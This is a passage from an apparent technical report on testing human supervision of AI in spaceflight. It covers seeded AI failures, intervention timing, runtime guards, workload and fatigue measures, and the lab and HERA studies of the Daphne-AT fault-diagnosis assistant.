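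DeepSpace-2 has not yet launched. In *We Built the Spacecraft* (June 2026), AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, expected a launch in the last quarter of the year. By late September, AstroForge's home page had a 2027 label above text that still gave the earlier date. The spacecraft is due to share a rocket with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third lunar lander. *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (Jspace News, 2026) listed IM-3 for early 2027 as of 16 November, and *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* (Asianet Newsable) reported a planned launch in March or April. If the two still fly together, Solo's shadow-mode test cannot begin before then.

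The flight could provide evidence about how often Solo and its human controllers disagree and which of them is right. It will be less informative about supervision, since AstroForge aims to operate without a controller.

### Crewed flight

Only a crewed flight combines the real vehicle with weightlessness, accumulated fatigue and real consequences. But test teams have the least freedom to introduce failures there, because deliberately sending a wrong steering command could put the crew in the danger that the test is meant to prevent.

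A safer option is to run a simulation during the flight. An astronaut who has spent three months on the space station could diagnose simulated faults on a laptop not connected to the station's systems. If the same astronaut did the task before launch, the team could compare the results to estimate how much spaceflight affects performance. The astronaut would still know that the faults were simulated.

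Real failures avoid that problem, but they happen one at a time, and the team cannot repeat them with a different crew or display. They are most useful for checking the simulator. If a real crew takes 40 seconds to diagnose a fault that simulator crews diagnosed in 15, the team should find out why before relying on its other simulator results.

### Choosing the participants

The best participants for a final test are the people who will do the job, with the training they will have when they do it. Astronauts should test a lander's controls, and power-system controllers should test a tool for diagnosing power faults. An astronaut is not a good substitute for a controller, who may have spent years learning what normal battery data look like.

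Astronauts and flight controllers are scarce, and the same failure can surprise each of them only once. A team with six early versions of a display can compare them using students in a microworld, discard the worst designs, and save the professionals for the last one or two.

Pilots fall somewhere in between. They have supervised automation and taken over by hand, so they suit early tests of handling qualities and takeover. But some of their habits may be wrong for spaceflight. For example, a pilot speeds up to catch an aircraft ahead, but a spacecraft that accelerates towards a distant target ahead of it in orbit climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls further behind.

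A study with students can show that one display works better than another, but it may not give a cautious estimate of how often astronauts would detect the aid's errors. Astronauts could do better or worse than students. A student may miss a bad diagnosis because they don't know the system, but may also check every recommendation because the aid is new. An astronaut who has seen the same aid give 500 correct answers knows more and may check less.

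Zhang and colleagues chose participants whose performance was consistently satisfactory during training, and all seven were men aged 22 to 24. Selecting by performance was reasonable for a study of brain signals, which needed people who could already do the task. In a safety test, however, excluding people who struggled in training would make the system look easier to supervise than it is, unless the programme also excluded such people from the job.

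The system's developers should not be participants, because they know where it is weak. Participants should know as much about those weaknesses as operators will know in service. If participants rehearse in training the exact failure that the team plans to introduce, the test will mainly measure their memory.

### Designing the failures

A seeded failure is a fault or wrong AI output that the test team introduces on purpose. If every seeded failure in a test is a loud alarm followed by an obviously bad command, operators may do well and still be unprepared for the failures that matter most. The team needs at least the first, second and fourth kinds in this table, along with cases in which the AI is right but appears to be wrong:

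| Situation | Example | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | Carbon dioxide rises, but the aid gives no alarm | Notice the change without a prompt |
| Confident wrong diagnosis | The aid blames an oxygen valve when the sensor is faulty | Check the evidence and reject the diagnosis |
| Correct action that looks wrong | A satellite turns away from its target to protect a sensor from the Sun | Find the reason and let it continue |
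| Operation outside the training data | A learned controller steers a spacecraft whose cargo has shifted | Recognise that its past record is a poor guide, and limit it or take over |

No alarm marks the start of a silent omission, so to measure intervention time the team has to decide in advance which change on the display counts as the first observable sign. It should also ask an expert who knows about the failure to find it using only the operator's display. If the expert cannot find it, the display lacks the necessary information, and testing more operators would be pointless.

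A wrong diagnosis from the aid has to be plausible. Few people would believe that a heater had caused a loss of oxygen. It is better to choose two faults that have similar symptoms but can be distinguished by checking other readings. For example, a falling oxygen reading could mean that the cabin is short of oxygen or that the sensor is faulty. If the cabin were losing oxygen, its pressure should also fall, unless extra nitrogen was replacing the oxygen. Steady pressure and no extra nitrogen therefore suggest a faulty sensor. The team can then check whether the operator looked at the pressure and nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis.

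If the test included no correct AI actions that look wrong, an operator could earn a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual. On a real mission, a controller with that habit might order the satellite in the table back to its target and expose the sensor to the Sun. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI when it is right as well as rejecting it when it is wrong, so the team has to count both kinds of mistake.

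Failures in conditions outside the training data are the hardest to write by hand, because a neural network's behaviour there is hard to predict. If the team invents the bad behaviour, the failure may be too obvious. The team can instead run the real network through many unusual simulated conditions and test participants on those in which it performs badly. Hobbs and colleagues used automated searches of this kind to look for weaknesses in their satellite's network. They also note that a trained network typically gives the same output for the same input. Each participant can therefore face the same failure at the start, although the situation will change once they intervene.

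### Why the first failure matters most

The first AI failure a participant sees is the closest a test can come to a failure in service after months of correct operation, because until then the participant has only seen the AI succeed. Afterwards, they know that the AI can be wrong and that the test team has planned failures, so they are likely to check it more carefully.

Averages can hide this change. Suppose 20 people each face ten wrong diagnoses. Eight miss the first one, but only one person misses each of the other nine. The group has missed 17 of 200 diagnoses, or 8.5 per cent, which looks like good supervision. Yet 40 per cent of the people missed the first failure, and that is the better estimate of the miss rate on a mission where failures are rare. The team should report first failures separately.

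Participants who see an aid give four wrong diagnoses out of 20 quickly learn to check everything. Operators have much less reason to check a real aid that is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses. At 20 diagnoses per session, reproducing that rate would take an average of 50 sessions per failure, and no team is likely to have that much of an astronaut's time. A practical compromise is to give each participant a long run of correct diagnoses before the first failure.

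The order of the failures can also affect the results. If everyone encounters the silent omission first and the wrong diagnosis second, the team cannot tell whether people caught more wrong diagnoses because these were easier to spot or because the omission had made them suspicious. Varying which failure comes first solves this but leaves fewer people starting with each one. With 20 participants and four situations, only five would encounter each situation first.

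The failure may be hard to keep secret among astronauts, because they train together and talk to one another. A participant who has heard from a colleague that the aid "goes wrong near the end" can no longer be tested on a true first failure. The team can prepare several equivalent failures, ask participants not to discuss them, and check afterwards what each person expected.

Later failures are still useful because they show what people can do when they are alert. If operators who are looking for a wrong diagnosis cannot find it, telling them to pay more attention will not help, and the team should change the display, the training or the AI.

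## Setting the time limit and the workload

One crew may easily handle a seeded failure that another crew cannot, because the second crew has half as long to respond or another alarm to deal with. After choosing the failures, a test team has to decide how much time the operator gets and how much other work the operator has to do in that time. Both should match the mission as closely as possible.

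### Measuring the intervention time

In an invented example of the time comparison, a lander's AI picks a landing site covered in boulders, which first appear on the crew's display when the lander is at a height of 150 metres. The lander descends at 3 metres per second and cannot change its site below 60 metres. The crew therefore has 90 metres of descent, or 30 seconds, in which to act.

The intervention time has four stages. This table follows one invented astronaut through them:

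| Stage | What marks its end | Time since the boulders appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Her eyes settle on the boulders | 9 s |
| Understanding | She says that the site is unsafe | 15 s |
| Deciding | She reaches for the control that selects a new site | 20 s |
| Acting | The software accepts the new site | 24 s |

She succeeds with six seconds to spare. The team can also use the split to find improvements. A faster control could save part of the last four seconds, but a display that highlighted boulders could save more, because noticing them took nine seconds.

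The team can get most of these times from an eye tracker, a voice recording and a log of control inputs. Understanding is the hardest stage to time because it may produce no visible action. The team can ask operators to think aloud, though talking may slow them down, or use the moment when they open the last reading they need for a correct diagnosis.

People take time to respond even to a prominent alarm. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people on AutoCAMS, the simulated cabin air system with a diagnosis aid. A master alarm turned from green to red at each fault, and participants took almost seven seconds on average to make their first diagnostic click. In the lander example, that delay would use nearly a quarter of the available time.

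The vehicle also needs time to respond to a command. The team can include that delay in the intervention time or allow for it when setting the last useful moment, but must not count it twice. In the lander example, the 60-metre limit already allows for the delay.

In a simulator test, the team should count operators who never intervene as too late. They have no intervention time to record, and leaving them out will make the system look safer than it is. Accident data has the same gap. Sherry and Bashatah's *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* examined 48 crashes involving automated cars but could not use 13 of them, in some cases because the driver took no action.

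### Why a median is the wrong pass mark

Suppose the team runs the lander scenario many times, with 30 seconds available to intervene, and finds a median intervention time of 24 seconds. A median below the limit isn't enough to pass, because up to half of the interventions could still have taken more than 30 seconds.

Response times usually bunch together at the fast end and trail off in a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often describes this shape well. The example assumes a log standard deviation of 0.28, which puts about two-thirds of the times between 18 and 32 seconds. The share of overrides that come too late is

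late share = 1 − Φ( ln(30 / 24) / 0.28 ) = 1 − Φ(0.80) ≈ 0.21

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. About 21 per cent of overrides come too late, although the median is six seconds inside the limit. The mean, about 25 seconds, would pass too. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 per cent of overrides are complete, is 24 × e^(1.645 × 0.28), or about 38 seconds, and it clearly fails.

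A better pass mark limits the share of late overrides directly. For aviation and automated vehicles, Sherry and Bashatah suggest that less than 0.1 per cent of interventions should be late. In the lander example, it would take about 57 seconds for 99.9 per cent of overrides to be complete, almost twice the time available. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail of the distribution of override times, which a test with a few dozen people cannot confirm.

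The time available also varies. If half of the landings descended at 2.5 metres per second and half at 3.5, the crew would have 36 seconds in the slow descents and about 26 in the fast ones. Roughly 7 per cent of overrides would be late in the slow descents and 40 per cent in the fast ones. The overall late share would rise to about 24 per cent, even though the average speed had not changed. The team should therefore compare the two times run by run instead of comparing averages.

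Airliner testing shows the risk of assuming a response time instead of measuring it. According to Sherry and Bashatah, US flight-test guidance has test pilots delay their response to an autopilot malfunction, to represent one second of detection and three of reaction. They trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond. If engineers applied the same four seconds to the lander, they would conclude that the crew had 26 seconds to spare.

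Rupert (2022), in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Technology for Moon Landings*, argues that regaining full situation awareness takes about 20 seconds, which he considers too long for an astronaut to take over a lunar landing safely. His figure comes from formation flying in high-performance aircraft, so it is a reason to run the test in a lander simulator but can't replace that test. Whether 20 seconds is too long also depends on when signs of the problem first appear.

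### When the operator cannot be fast enough

Sometimes no amount of training will let an operator respond in time. Sherry and Bashatah judged that harder braking would have prevented three of the ten rear-end car crashes they could analyse. In the other seven, the car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late for any driver to stop. A lander programme with this problem can give the operator more time or stop relying on the operator to handle that failure.

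An earlier warning gives the crew more time without changing the descent. In the lander example, the crew needs 38 seconds for 95 per cent of overrides to succeed, so the boulders would have to be visible at about 174 metres instead of 150. This might require a better camera or a program that predicts trouble before it is visible. Hobbs and colleagues monitored their satellite with such a program, a statistical model that predicts the neural network's performance from its internal activity. The model also produces a score that shows when conditions differ from those it was built on, in which case its predictions deserve less confidence. But earlier warnings are based on less evidence, and frequent false warnings distract the crew and may lead them to ignore the warning.

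A slower approach has the same effect. At about 2.4 metres per second, the lander would take 38 seconds to descend from 150 to 60 metres and would burn its engines for eight seconds longer. To meet the 0.1 per cent mark, it would have to slow to 1.6 metres per second. Mission planners might accept the extra eight seconds but reject a descent at 1.6 metres per second.

If neither change is enough, the vehicle needs a runtime guard.

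### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard sits between the AI and the vehicle. Every time the AI issues a command, the guard checks whether the command would break a limit, such as a minimum distance from another spacecraft. It passes safe commands on unchanged and blocks or changes the others. It does this within one cycle of the control software, without waiting for a person to notice a problem.

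Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check a command. The guard can test it against a formula for the limit, or calculate the vehicle's path some time ahead and check whether that path stays safe. The second method helps when engineers cannot write the limit as a formula.

A guard can intervene in two ways. A switching guard disconnects the AI and hands control to something simpler, such as a routine that points a satellite's solar panels at the Sun and contacts the ground. A filtering guard leaves the AI in control but replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Filtering disturbs the mission less and can enforce many limits at once, but it needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. A guard that can change only the destination tends to intervene more often than necessary.

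A common formula for filtering makes the vehicle slow down as it nears a limit. In the lander example, engineers could forbid descent below 60 metres until an independent sensor has found the site clear. If *h* is the height above that limit, the guard might require

descent speed ≤ 0.05 × *h*

with *h* in metres and speed in metres per second. At 150 metres, the rule allows 4.5 metres per second, so the AI's 3 metres per second passes unchanged. The guard begins to slow the lander at 120 metres, and at 80 metres it allows only 1 metre per second. If the lander can follow these speeds exactly, it reaches 65 metres after about a minute instead of 28 seconds, which gives nearly every astronaut in the example time to choose another site. The engines burn propellant throughout, so a second guard would have to order an abort before too little remained.

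*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate design for satellites that work close to one another. The programme, a US Air Force research effort known as STARS, built a guard that enforces 14 limits on motion, power, temperature and the satellite's relation to nearby objects. The guard filters commands to enforce limits that engineers can express in a suitable formula, and switches controllers to enforce others, such as the limit on fuel use. The programme analysed the guard in simulation, but the paper's account of the satellite flight leaves out how it performed in orbit, so those results are still unpublished.

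### What remains for the operator to supervise

In the STARS design, the operator chooses which trained neural network to use and sets the limits that the guard enforces. A display shows both the action the network selected and the action the satellite took. If the result is still unacceptable, the operator can send scripted commands that override the network.

This is slower work than catching a bad command in seconds, but it isn't necessarily easier. A guard enforces only the limits it was given. If the lander's guard checks for boulders but not for soft ground, the AI can choose a soft site without triggering it. If the guard relies on the same faulty map as the AI, it will approve the AI's mistake. The operator also has to notice when a mission is safe but failing, such as when an inspection satellite stays clear of every object but takes no photographs.

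How often the guard changes the AI's commands is useful evidence. If it changes one command in a thousand, it is probably doing its job, but changing every third command suggests that the AI is in conditions it cannot handle. Training can make this evidence harder to interpret. STARS researchers found that networks trained with a guard learned to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it stepped in.

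The STARS team based its display on established design principles but left studies with operators to future work. Such a study would need seeded failures in the guard as well as in the AI. For example, the team could give the guard a wrong limit and see whether operators work out why the satellite repeatedly fails to make a sensible manoeuvre. It could also check whether operators know at each moment if the AI or the guard is steering.

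### Adding the rest of the job

An operator who has nothing to do except wait for the AI to fail will respond faster than one with a full set of duties. The team can add load in several ways:

- **Secondary tasks** occupy attention at regular intervals. The best ones come from the real job, such as logging a tank pressure every minute.
- **Simultaneous alarms** force the operator to decide what to deal with first. The AI might give a wrong diagnosis of a power fault while a harmless but noisy cooling alarm is sounding.
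- **Radio traffic** competes for listening and speaking. Some messages should be for other people, so that the operator has to listen before ignoring them.
- **Time of day** changes alertness without adding any work.

Time of day and workload can combine in ways that separate tests would miss. Clegg and colleagues also gave 47 students the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which they tracked a target, managed fuel tanks, answered radio calls and watched a panel of lights and scales. Each student did one of the study's two tasks at 5 am and the other at 5 pm, without losing a night's sleep. Those who did the battery in the afternoon noticed 85 per cent of the red warning lights, compared with 64 per cent in the early morning. The drop appeared only when the tracking was difficult. Most other scores hardly changed, so a test that measured only tracking and radio calls would not have detected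 the effect of the early hour.

A NASA design applies the same idea to supervising a lunar landing. In *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*, McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues describe a tablet task in which the user studies a map of the planned site and then supervises an automated approach from 1,200 metres. The guidance sometimes aims 25 metres off target, and hazards may cover the site. The user has to divert the lander when either problem makes the landing unsafe. At the same time, the user keeps four gauges within limits and responds to a communications light, and these added tasks can be set to easy or hard. The software records how long the user takes to begin and complete a diversion, and the errors made on the gauges.

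McDonnell and colleagues have published the design but no results. The planned landing is safe in only five of the 30 scenarios. If participants see all 30 equally often, they will learn that diverting is usually correct. The task is therefore better suited to comparing easy and hard workloads than to estimating how often crews miss a rare error.

The extra work also needs a limit, because if the team adds tasks until everyone fails, it learns only that people can be overloaded. The team can set a defensible level by finding the busiest few minutes of the mission timeline in which the failure could plausibly occur and reproducing the operator's tasks from those minutes.

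### Measuring the workload

The team also has to check how much workload the operator experienced. NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* recommends the Bedford scale for formal verification and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) during development.

An operator using the Bedford scale answers whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether the workload was satisfactory without a reduction. An operator who answers yes to all three questions chooses a rating from 1 to 3. Answering no to the third question means a rating from 4 to 6, no to the second means 7 to 9, and no to the first means 10. NASA's pass marks of 3 and 6 are therefore the upper limits of the first two bands.

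The scale is quick to use, and its ratings are easy to compare with a pass mark, but a single rating can miss a short peak in workload. An astronaut might rate a ten-minute descent at 3 although she had no spare capacity for the 20 seconds in which the AI went wrong. Rating each phase separately reduces this problem. A rating also doesn't show what caused the workload, so NASA wants test teams to collect specific comments with it.

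The NASA-TLX has six parts: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. Operators rate each one, usually from 0 to 100. They then compare the parts in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to the load. Six parts make 15 pairs, and the number of times a part wins is its weight:

overall score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

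Suppose an operator rates time pressure at 90 and chooses it in four of the 15 paired comparisons. Time pressure then adds 90 × 4 / 15, or 24 points, to the overall score. Engineers might slow the approach if time pressure contributes heavily to the score, while a high contribution from frustration might point to a confusing menu. The overall score is less informative, because a rushed operator and a frustrated one can both score 60. Operators also fill in the questionnaire afterwards, from memory, and the paired comparisons take time that a crew may not have.

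Secondary tasks can measure workload as well as add to it. If an operator answers a communications check in two seconds during quiet periods and in four while diagnosing a fault, the diagnosis is probably taking most of their attention. This measure doesn't depend on the operator's opinion and can show changes from minute to minute. But people choose what to neglect. One operator may let the checks slip to concentrate on the fault, while another answers every check promptly and diagnoses the fault late. The team therefore has to tell participants which task comes first and analyse the two scores together.

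Physiological measures, including heart rate, brain activity and eye movements, don't require the operator to answer questions, so they don't interrupt the task. But they are indirect, because heat, physical effort and worry also raise heart rate, and pupils respond to light. People differ so much that Zhang and colleagues built a separate model for each participant in the cabin air simulation. An astronaut's readings may also shift in weightlessness, when fluid moves towards the head, so a model built on the ground may need recalibrating in orbit. Eye movements look promising for supervision in particular. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports different eye-movement patterns for operators who have disengaged from a supervisory task and those whose vigilance has fallen.

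Each measure fails in a different way, so a team learns most when the measures give conflicting results. For example, an operator who reports a low workload but misses half of the communications checks may have stopped paying attention.

### Too little load

An operator with too little to do can also miss a failure. NASA links low workload to boredom, drifting attention and high error rates, and notes that automation can cause low workload by leaving people with only monitoring to do. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not maintain effective attention for hours. It adds that operators of very reliable systems come to underestimate the chance of error. More reliable automation may therefore make supervision worse, although the overall risk can still fall because there are fewer errors to catch.

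To test for underload, the team needs long periods in which nothing happens. It could introduce the same wrong command after ten minutes for half of the participants and after three hours for the rest, then compare how many in each group notice. NASA sets a maximum workload but no minimum, so the team also needs to measure attention. Eye tracking, or one unexpected question near the end, would interfere less than frequent prompts, which would keep people awake.

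### Supervising after a night without sleep

Crews will sometimes supervise AI when they are tired. In the best-known AutoCAMS experiment on fatigue, tired operators were less likely than rested ones to accept whatever the software recommended.

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology published the experiment in 2011. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours and tested them before the experiment began. Half of the students used an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half used one that also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Each student worked two sessions one week apart, one in the daytime and one from 4 am to 8 am after more than 20 hours awake.

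Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and students used the aid in the middle three. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions before giving its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. This happened in the daytime for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

Seven of the 16 daytime students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with only one of the 16 tired students. At night, students spent an average of 22.7 seconds checking a diagnosis before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 seconds in the day, and they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings instead of 92 per cent. The seven daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only about 62 per cent of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

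The researchers concluded that tired people knew they were impaired and worked harder to compensate, but that compensation had drawbacks. At night, the students rated their effort higher and became slower at a communications check as the session went on. Students with the more automated aid also had more trouble diagnosing faults when they had to work without it in the last block, and this effect was larger at night. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a related problem in simulated air traffic control, where people with more automation were slower to resolve conflicts the automation had missed.

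The difference between seven and one is striking, but each group had only 16 students. The groups also differed in more than tiredness, because the students who faced the failure in the daytime had first worked with the aid at night. The students had only one bad night, and an alarm announced each fault. An astronaut who has slept badly for weeks and has to notice an error without an alarm may not be able to compensate as they did.

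Clegg and colleagues' test at 5 am partly supports the result. Their early-morning participants also checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group, and went through more diagnostic steps when the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis. But this did not help them find the right answer. Across both groups, diagnostic accuracy fell from 89 per cent when the aid was right to 17 per cent at its first failure, with no significant difference between them. The participants had less than an hour of training on the system, so many may not have known enough to interpret what they checked.

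A test team should schedule some sessions at the hours when the crew will actually work, and continue each session past the first failure. A tired operator may catch the AI's error but then struggle with the manual work that follows.

### Operating a vehicle just after a long flight

Weightlessness creates a different problem, because the body adapts to it and has to readjust when gravity returns. *Overview of Human Research Program (HRP) Sponsored Sensorimotor Research* (Wood, 2024) lists poorer manual control of vehicles among the possible effects. A crew that lands on Mars after months in space will be readjusting just when it may need to take over.

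Moore, Dilda and colleagues (2019), in *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, measured the effect in eight male astronauts who had spent an average of 171 days on the space station. They tested the astronauts before the flight and about one, four and eight days after landing. In one task, the astronauts drove a simulated car along three kilometres of winding mountain road, in a cabin that moved with the car. Twelve people on the ground did the same tests with the same eight-month gap to show the effect of lost practice, and another nine did them after 30 hours of sleep restriction to show the effect of fatigue.

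| Astronauts' average result | Before flight | About a day after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the wrong lane | 8.6% | 25.6% |
| Crossings into the wrong lane | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| Time to return to the right lane | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Tracking error, tracking a target only | 41 pixels | 37 pixels |
| Tracking error, while also entering codes | 48 pixels | 93 pixels |

The last two rows matter most for supervision. The astronauts could follow a moving target with a computer mouse as well as before, but their tracking error nearly doubled when they also had to enter four-digit codes. A takeover test with no other work would not have shown this increase. Neither ground group got worse at driving or at tracking while entering codes, which suggests that lost practice and one night's fatigue were not the main causes. The astronauts' driving and tracking had recovered by the second test after landing.

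The size of the danger is less certain. On a second course, where drivers weaved between cones, the astronauts did about as well as before the flight. The eight-month ground group, who drove faster, spent about 25 per cent of the time in the wrong lane. The astronauts had become much worse on this measure, but they were no worse than ordinary drivers. Whoever sets a pass mark for a lander would have to decide whether to apply it to the change in a person's performance or the level they reach.

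No one in the study supervised automation, and a car is a poor model of a lander. The astronauts also had about 20 hours or more to recover before testing, whereas a landing crew would have none. But astronauts who land on the Moon will usually have spent far less than six months in weightlessness. Moore and colleagues recommended refresher training shortly before landing, tests that crew members can use to check their own fitness, and caution in giving second tasks to anyone flying by hand.

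A flight study should provide closer evidence. NASA's *Simulating Manual Piloting for Moon Landings* describes laptop simulations of lunar landings that astronauts complete before, during and right after their missions. McDonnell and colleagues plan to add their supervision task to a study of this kind to see whether astronauts who have just returned can still catch a wrong landing target while watching four gauges.

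## Testing whether operators understand what the AI is doing

An astronaut may notice that a lander is heading for the wrong site and divert it without knowing why the AI guidance chose that site. If the guidance used an out-of-date map, she may accept the next site it picks from the same map. A test of understanding therefore has to examine what she knows about the AI as well as what she does.

A test team can't observe understanding directly, so it needs questions with right answers. Suppose a satellite's AI starts turning away from its target. A controller who understands the AI can answer four questions:

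- **What is it doing?** It is turning the sensor away from the target.
- **Why?** The Sun is getting too close to the sensor's line of sight.
- **What will it do next?** It will turn back once the Sun is clear.
- **When will it fail?** It will probably point badly if the satellite's mass has changed, because it never trained on that case.

The first three answers make up situation awareness. The fourth requires knowledge of the AI itself, and on a normal day a controller can have excellent situation awareness without that knowledge.

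### Freezing the simulation

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. In a test with a simulated cabin and a diagnosis aid, it would work like this:

1. Before the test, the team uses the task analysis to list what the operator needs to know at each stage, and writes a question for each item.
2. During the run, the simulation stops at a moment the operator can't predict, and the displays go blank.
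3. The operator answers a few questions from memory, such as "Which component does the aid blame?" and "Will the oxygen level be above or below the limit in two minutes?"
4. The simulation resumes, and stops again later with different questions.
5. Afterwards, the team compares each answer with the simulation's own record.

Guessing alone gives an average score of 25 per cent on questions with four options, so a score of 60 per cent represents knowing (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 47 per cent, of the answers.

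The questions can also change how operators behave. An operator asked about nitrogen flow will probably watch it from then on, so the team should mix important questions with unimportant ones and introduce the first seeded failure before asking any question that hints at it. Blanking the displays also makes the test partly one of memory. It is reasonable to expect a pilot near the ground to remember readings, but flight controllers have hundreds of them on display and need to know where to look more than what each number was.

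### Asking questions during the task

Another method leaves the displays on and the simulation running. A colleague radios to ask whether the operator can take a question and, once the operator agrees, asks, for example, which tank the software will switch to next. The team records the answer, how long the operator took to agree, and how long they took to answer the question. A long delay in agreeing suggests a heavy workload, while a long delay in answering suggests that the operator had to search for the information.

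Asking questions while the simulation runs suits mission control well, because controllers answer such questions in their normal work. But each question adds work. In a landing with 30 seconds to intervene, a question that takes five seconds to answer could cause the failure the team is trying to measure. Freezing the simulation to ask questions is therefore better for short, urgent tasks.

### Predicting the AI's next action

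In a prediction test, the team pauses the simulation just before the AI acts and asks the operator what the AI will do. This is the most direct check on whether the operator understands the AI, but the overall score can be misleading. Suppose that in 20 pauses the AI continues with its current plan 16 times and changes it four times. An operator could score 80 per cent without understanding the AI, by always answering "it will continue". The team should therefore report accuracy on the four changes separately.

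The same method can test whether operators know when the AI will fail. The team shows them a situation, hides the AI's answer and asks whether they expect it to be right. If the AI is wrong in five of 20 cases and an operator doubts eight answers, four of which are wrong, the operator has anticipated 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly doubted four of the 15 correct answers. The team needs both figures because an operator who doubts every answer will anticipate every error.

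### Explaining a decision afterwards

After a run, the team can replay it and ask the operator to explain what the AI did at a chosen moment. Two assessors who don't know which display the operator used then score the explanation against a prepared list of facts. Questions about changed conditions are especially good tests of understanding. An operator who believes the satellite turned to protect its sensor from the Sun should be able to say what it would have done with the Sun on the other side, and the team can run that case to check the answer.

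Hindsight is the main weakness, because operators who have seen the outcome can construct a sensible explanation that they did not have in mind at the time. Explanations are also harder to score when the AI is a neural network, because there may be no agreed account of why it acted as it did. In that case, the team can change one input at a time, see which changes alter the network's output, and score the operator's explanation against those results.

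### Why ratings are a weak substitute

Many studies skip these tests and ask participants to rate themselves. A common questionnaire is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which combines ratings of the person's understanding, the demand on their attention and the attention they had available:

score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 4, supply at 4 and demand at 6, which gives a score of 2. If a new aid makes the task easier and demand drops to 3, the score rises to 5, although the operator understands no more than before. Self-ratings also don't show what a person doesn't know. Someone who has confidently accepted a wrong diagnosis will rate their own understanding highly.

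Trusting an AI is different from understanding it. Trust affects whether people follow the AI, but a high trust rating is desirable only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave three groups a fault-diagnosis assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected participants' performance and their confidence in their answers, but had no significant effect on their trust or self-rated situation awareness. With 30 participants in total, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Each participant also used only one version and so had no other to compare it with, but a crew with one assistant on board would be in the same position.

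### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

The assistant in that experiment was Daphne, which researchers at Texas A&M University developed to help crews deal with life support faults when they can't wait for advice from Earth. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, Daphne-AT. It receives live telemetry and alerts the crew when a reading leaves its normal range. The crew can click through its displays or type questions. It suggests a cause and a repair, relying mostly on a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked facts about components, their faults and the procedures that fix them. Engineers can inspect those facts, so this version is more like conventional automation than like a chatbot that composes its own answers.

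*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the assistant with 12 people who had a background in science or engineering and an average age of about 25. Each person had one session with the assistant and one without. In each session, they tried to resolve five time-sensitive faults, such as a failure of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide. They carried out the repairs in a virtual model of the HERA habitat, following HERA crew procedures.

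| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (SART) | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The differences in faults resolved and workload were statistically significant. The difference in situation awareness fell just short of significance (p = 0.052), and Texas A&M Engineering later reported no significant change. Ratings on two parts of the questionnaire, attentional demand and understanding, did improve. Participants were also faster when using the assistant, and more than 70 per cent considered it reliable and trustworthy.

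These gains are large for such a small study. They show that Daphne-AT helped novices fix faults, but not whether the novices understood it, because a participant who followed a correct diagnosis without reading the evidence earned the same score as one who had checked it.

### Daphne-AT in HERA

The HERA study used older and more experienced people, including engineers and pilots, during 45-day simulated missions. Selva and colleagues describe the design for the first mission, which ran from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, with Daphne-AT for half of them.

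After that mission, the researchers reported significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness in all their results so far. Texas A&M Engineering later reported, however, that Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long the HERA participants took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who led the research, attributed part of the difference from the laboratory results to training and experience, since the HERA crews had more time to learn the assistant and more practice with the faults. The programme notes for his interview with TWiT (2025), a podcast network, also list trust and task complexity as influences on the assistant's effect.

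Selva's explanation is plausible, because a crew that already knows which valve to close gains little from software that names it. But the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 HERA participants in four missions, although Texas A&M Engineering's account mentions eight crews of four. If all 16 followed the design of the first mission, the individual sessions produced only 48 attempts with the assistant and 48 without.

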